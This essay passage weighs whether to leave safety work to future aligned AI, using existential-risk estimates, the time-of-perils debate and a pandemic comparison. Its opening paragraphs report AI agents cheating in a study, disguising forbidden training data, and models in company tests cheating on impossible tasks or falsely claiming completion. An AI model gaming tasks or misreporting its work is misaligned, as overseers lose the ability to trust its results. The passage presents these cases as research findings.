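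The Anthropic study has a small version of this problem. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it had tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. However, the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the model that confirmed the cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so they could have overlooked the same things.

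AI systems may also cheat more when they can't succeed honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 per cent of samples. These tests don't measure how often AI would cheat in ordinary research, but some alignment problems may prove impossible in the time available.

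Deferral is therefore safest for problems whose solutions people can check, as they can check a proposed drug in a clinical trial. No equivalent test exists for a judgement that the next AI can be trusted with a country's weapons, so people have more reason to work on how to make such judgements before they need them.

Good advice helps only if people follow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials already choose advisers partly for their loyalty and ideology. They also cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. So AI can sometimes change minds, but the experiment was on individuals, whereas a minister may lose her job for following unwelcome advice.

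### Which danger comes first

If aligned AI could remove other dangers, it would be better to have it before they arrive. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 10 per cent. His estimates for engineered pandemics and other new human-made dangers add up to about 8 per cent. If people face AI first and aligned AI then removes the other dangers, the total risk is 10 per cent. If they face the other dangers first, the total risk is 1 − 0.92 × 0.90, or just over 17 per cent.

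Speeding up AI to gain from having it first would leave less time for alignment research. In the earlier example with logarithmic returns, halving the total work lowered the chance of success by 7.5 percentage points. Bringing AI forward enough to halve the work on alignment would therefore cancel the whole gain.

Delaying AI adds little risk if the only other dangers are steady ones. Ord's estimates for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters come to about 0.3 per cent a century, or 0.003 percentage points a year. On the same logarithmic assumptions, an extra year would gain about one percentage point for a field of 1,100 people that had already done 11,000 researcher-years. Most of the case for getting AI sooner must therefore rest on the dangers of other new technologies.

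It also depends on AI making those technologies safer. If AI instead doubled the 8 per cent risk, the total would be about 24 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think rapid technological progress would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, although it would also bring better protection. They recommend stockpiling protective equipment, building systems to track new pathogens and installing ultraviolet lights to disinfect indoor air. If AI helps someone design a virus before it helps others stop one, AI arriving early makes this work more urgent.

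People may also have selfish reasons to accept the gamble. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even riskier gambles with AI, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

The date of AI's arrival can also change priorities within other fields. In the young-field example, risk A had a 1 per cent chance of arriving in ten years, risk B had a 4 per cent chance of arriving in fifty, and work on A was worth 7.5 times as much as work on B. If there is a 30 per cent chance that AI arrives between the two dates and removes B, the chance of facing B falls to 2.8 per cent, and work on A becomes worth 10.7 times as much as work on B. If AI doubled B's likelihood in those cases instead, the chance of facing B would rise to 5.2 per cent, and work on A would be worth 5.8 times as much.

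### Will the danger pass?

The strongest form of deferral assumes that humanity has to get through one dangerous period, after which aligned AI keeps it safe. People who expect risk to be high now and very low later call this period the time of perils.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that high risk can weaken the case for reducing risk, unless the dangerous period is short enough and followed by enough safety. He doubts that the danger will end that way, and examines the question in *High risk, low reward* (2023). According to Riley Harris's summary, the dangerous period would have to last less than 50 centuries, and the risk would then have to fall below 1 per cent a century.

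Some people expect humanity to become wiser, but Thorstad has so far found no precise account of how that would reduce the risk. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this the best argument, but in the economic model behind it, the danger comes from consumption, while the most worrying risks seem to come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from some disasters, but probably not from misaligned AI or bioterrorism.

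He discusses AI only in a footnote. A reader of Harris's summary objected that AI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils, so setting it aside meant attacking a straw man. Another reader replied that the idea of a godlike AI that fixes everything forever was popular in a few subcultures but "severely unproven", though he later agreed that it deserved more than a footnote.

David Bernard of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lists 18 premises that the AI-specific argument may need. For example, aligned AI must be able to deal with every other existential risk, prevent anyone from deploying a misaligned rival and remain aligned indefinitely. Bad actors must never control it, and there must be no fatal dangers that nobody has thought of. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had a 75 per cent chance of being true, the argument would have a 0.56 per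 cent chance of holding.

Bernard offers this figure only as an illustration, and it is probably too pessimistic for someone who accepts the 75 per cent. The premises aren't independent, since an AI that could prevent every engineered pandemic might well be able to stop a misaligned rival too. But he also describes plausible futures in which the story fails. AI might make people richer without making them safer, or it might advance bioengineering faster than anyone can manage the risks. Humanity might also survive this period with AI's help but face another deadly danger later.

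*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, defends a more modest claim. At a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. But the paper assigns a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something, such as a benign superintelligence, will make survival secure. Even 5 per cent would make long-term survival about 1,100 times as likely as the constant rate implies. When a reader asked why the figure should be 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50, the answer was that it was a subjective judgement. At 0.5 per cent, survival would still be about 110 times as likely.

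A funder who leaves a problem in asteroid defence to AI needs the AI only to solve that problem before an asteroid hits, not to stay aligned for a million years or prevent every war. Thorstad's doubts therefore weaken the claim that getting through the next few decades secures an enormous future more than they weaken the case for leaving a particular task until later. They still matter for the overall balance of effort, because if new dangers keep appearing after advanced AI, people will have to keep preparing for them, and there is less reason to concentrate everything on the years before it arrives.

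### Putting another technology in AI's place

The substitution test shows how many of these reasons really depend on AI. Here an engineered virus takes its place:

| Reason to act early | Does it still work for a virus? |
|---|---|
| Few people will have worked on the early case | Yes, if the field will grow |
| We can foresee the near future better | Yes |
| Rules made now will last | Yes, for example rules on who may make dangerous viruses |
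| Preparation takes years | Yes, for example building vaccine factories |
| Nobody yet knows who will gain power | Rarely, because a pandemic seldom has a winner |
| The new technology will solve later problems | No |
| Work now can improve the help it gives | No |

MacAskill and Moorhouse write about AI, but their points about precedents and slow preparation would suit a report on pandemics.

Some technologies other than AI can also justify deferring work. If cheap fusion power were likely by 2045, engineers could reasonably put off designing the gas power stations of the 2050s. They would still have to cut emissions before fusion arrived, because the carbon dioxide would stay in the air. Fusion would help with energy and a few related problems, whereas capable AI might help with almost any research problem, including how to make AI safe.

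Science as a whole is a closer substitute, since it can both create dangers and protect people from them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares a dangerous period that begins next year with one that begins in fifteen years. Using a level of danger derived from superforecasters' estimates, it finds essentially no difference in the return on science. In another case, the return is about 5 per cent lower if the danger begins immediately. The paper calculates whether science is worth funding, not how much good an extra hour of prevention would do on either date. But it suggests that a large change in timing can make little difference to a decision.

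The test gives a different answer if AI still provides the help and only the problem changes. Suppose a foundation works only on pandemics and expects aligned AI to make new viruses much easier to stop by 2045. It has a reason to focus on the years before 2045, even if the number of people working on pandemics stays the same every decade. The foundation would have to reconsider if it lost confidence in AI, though a reader who saw only its grants might think it was relying on the general argument for prioritizing early risks.
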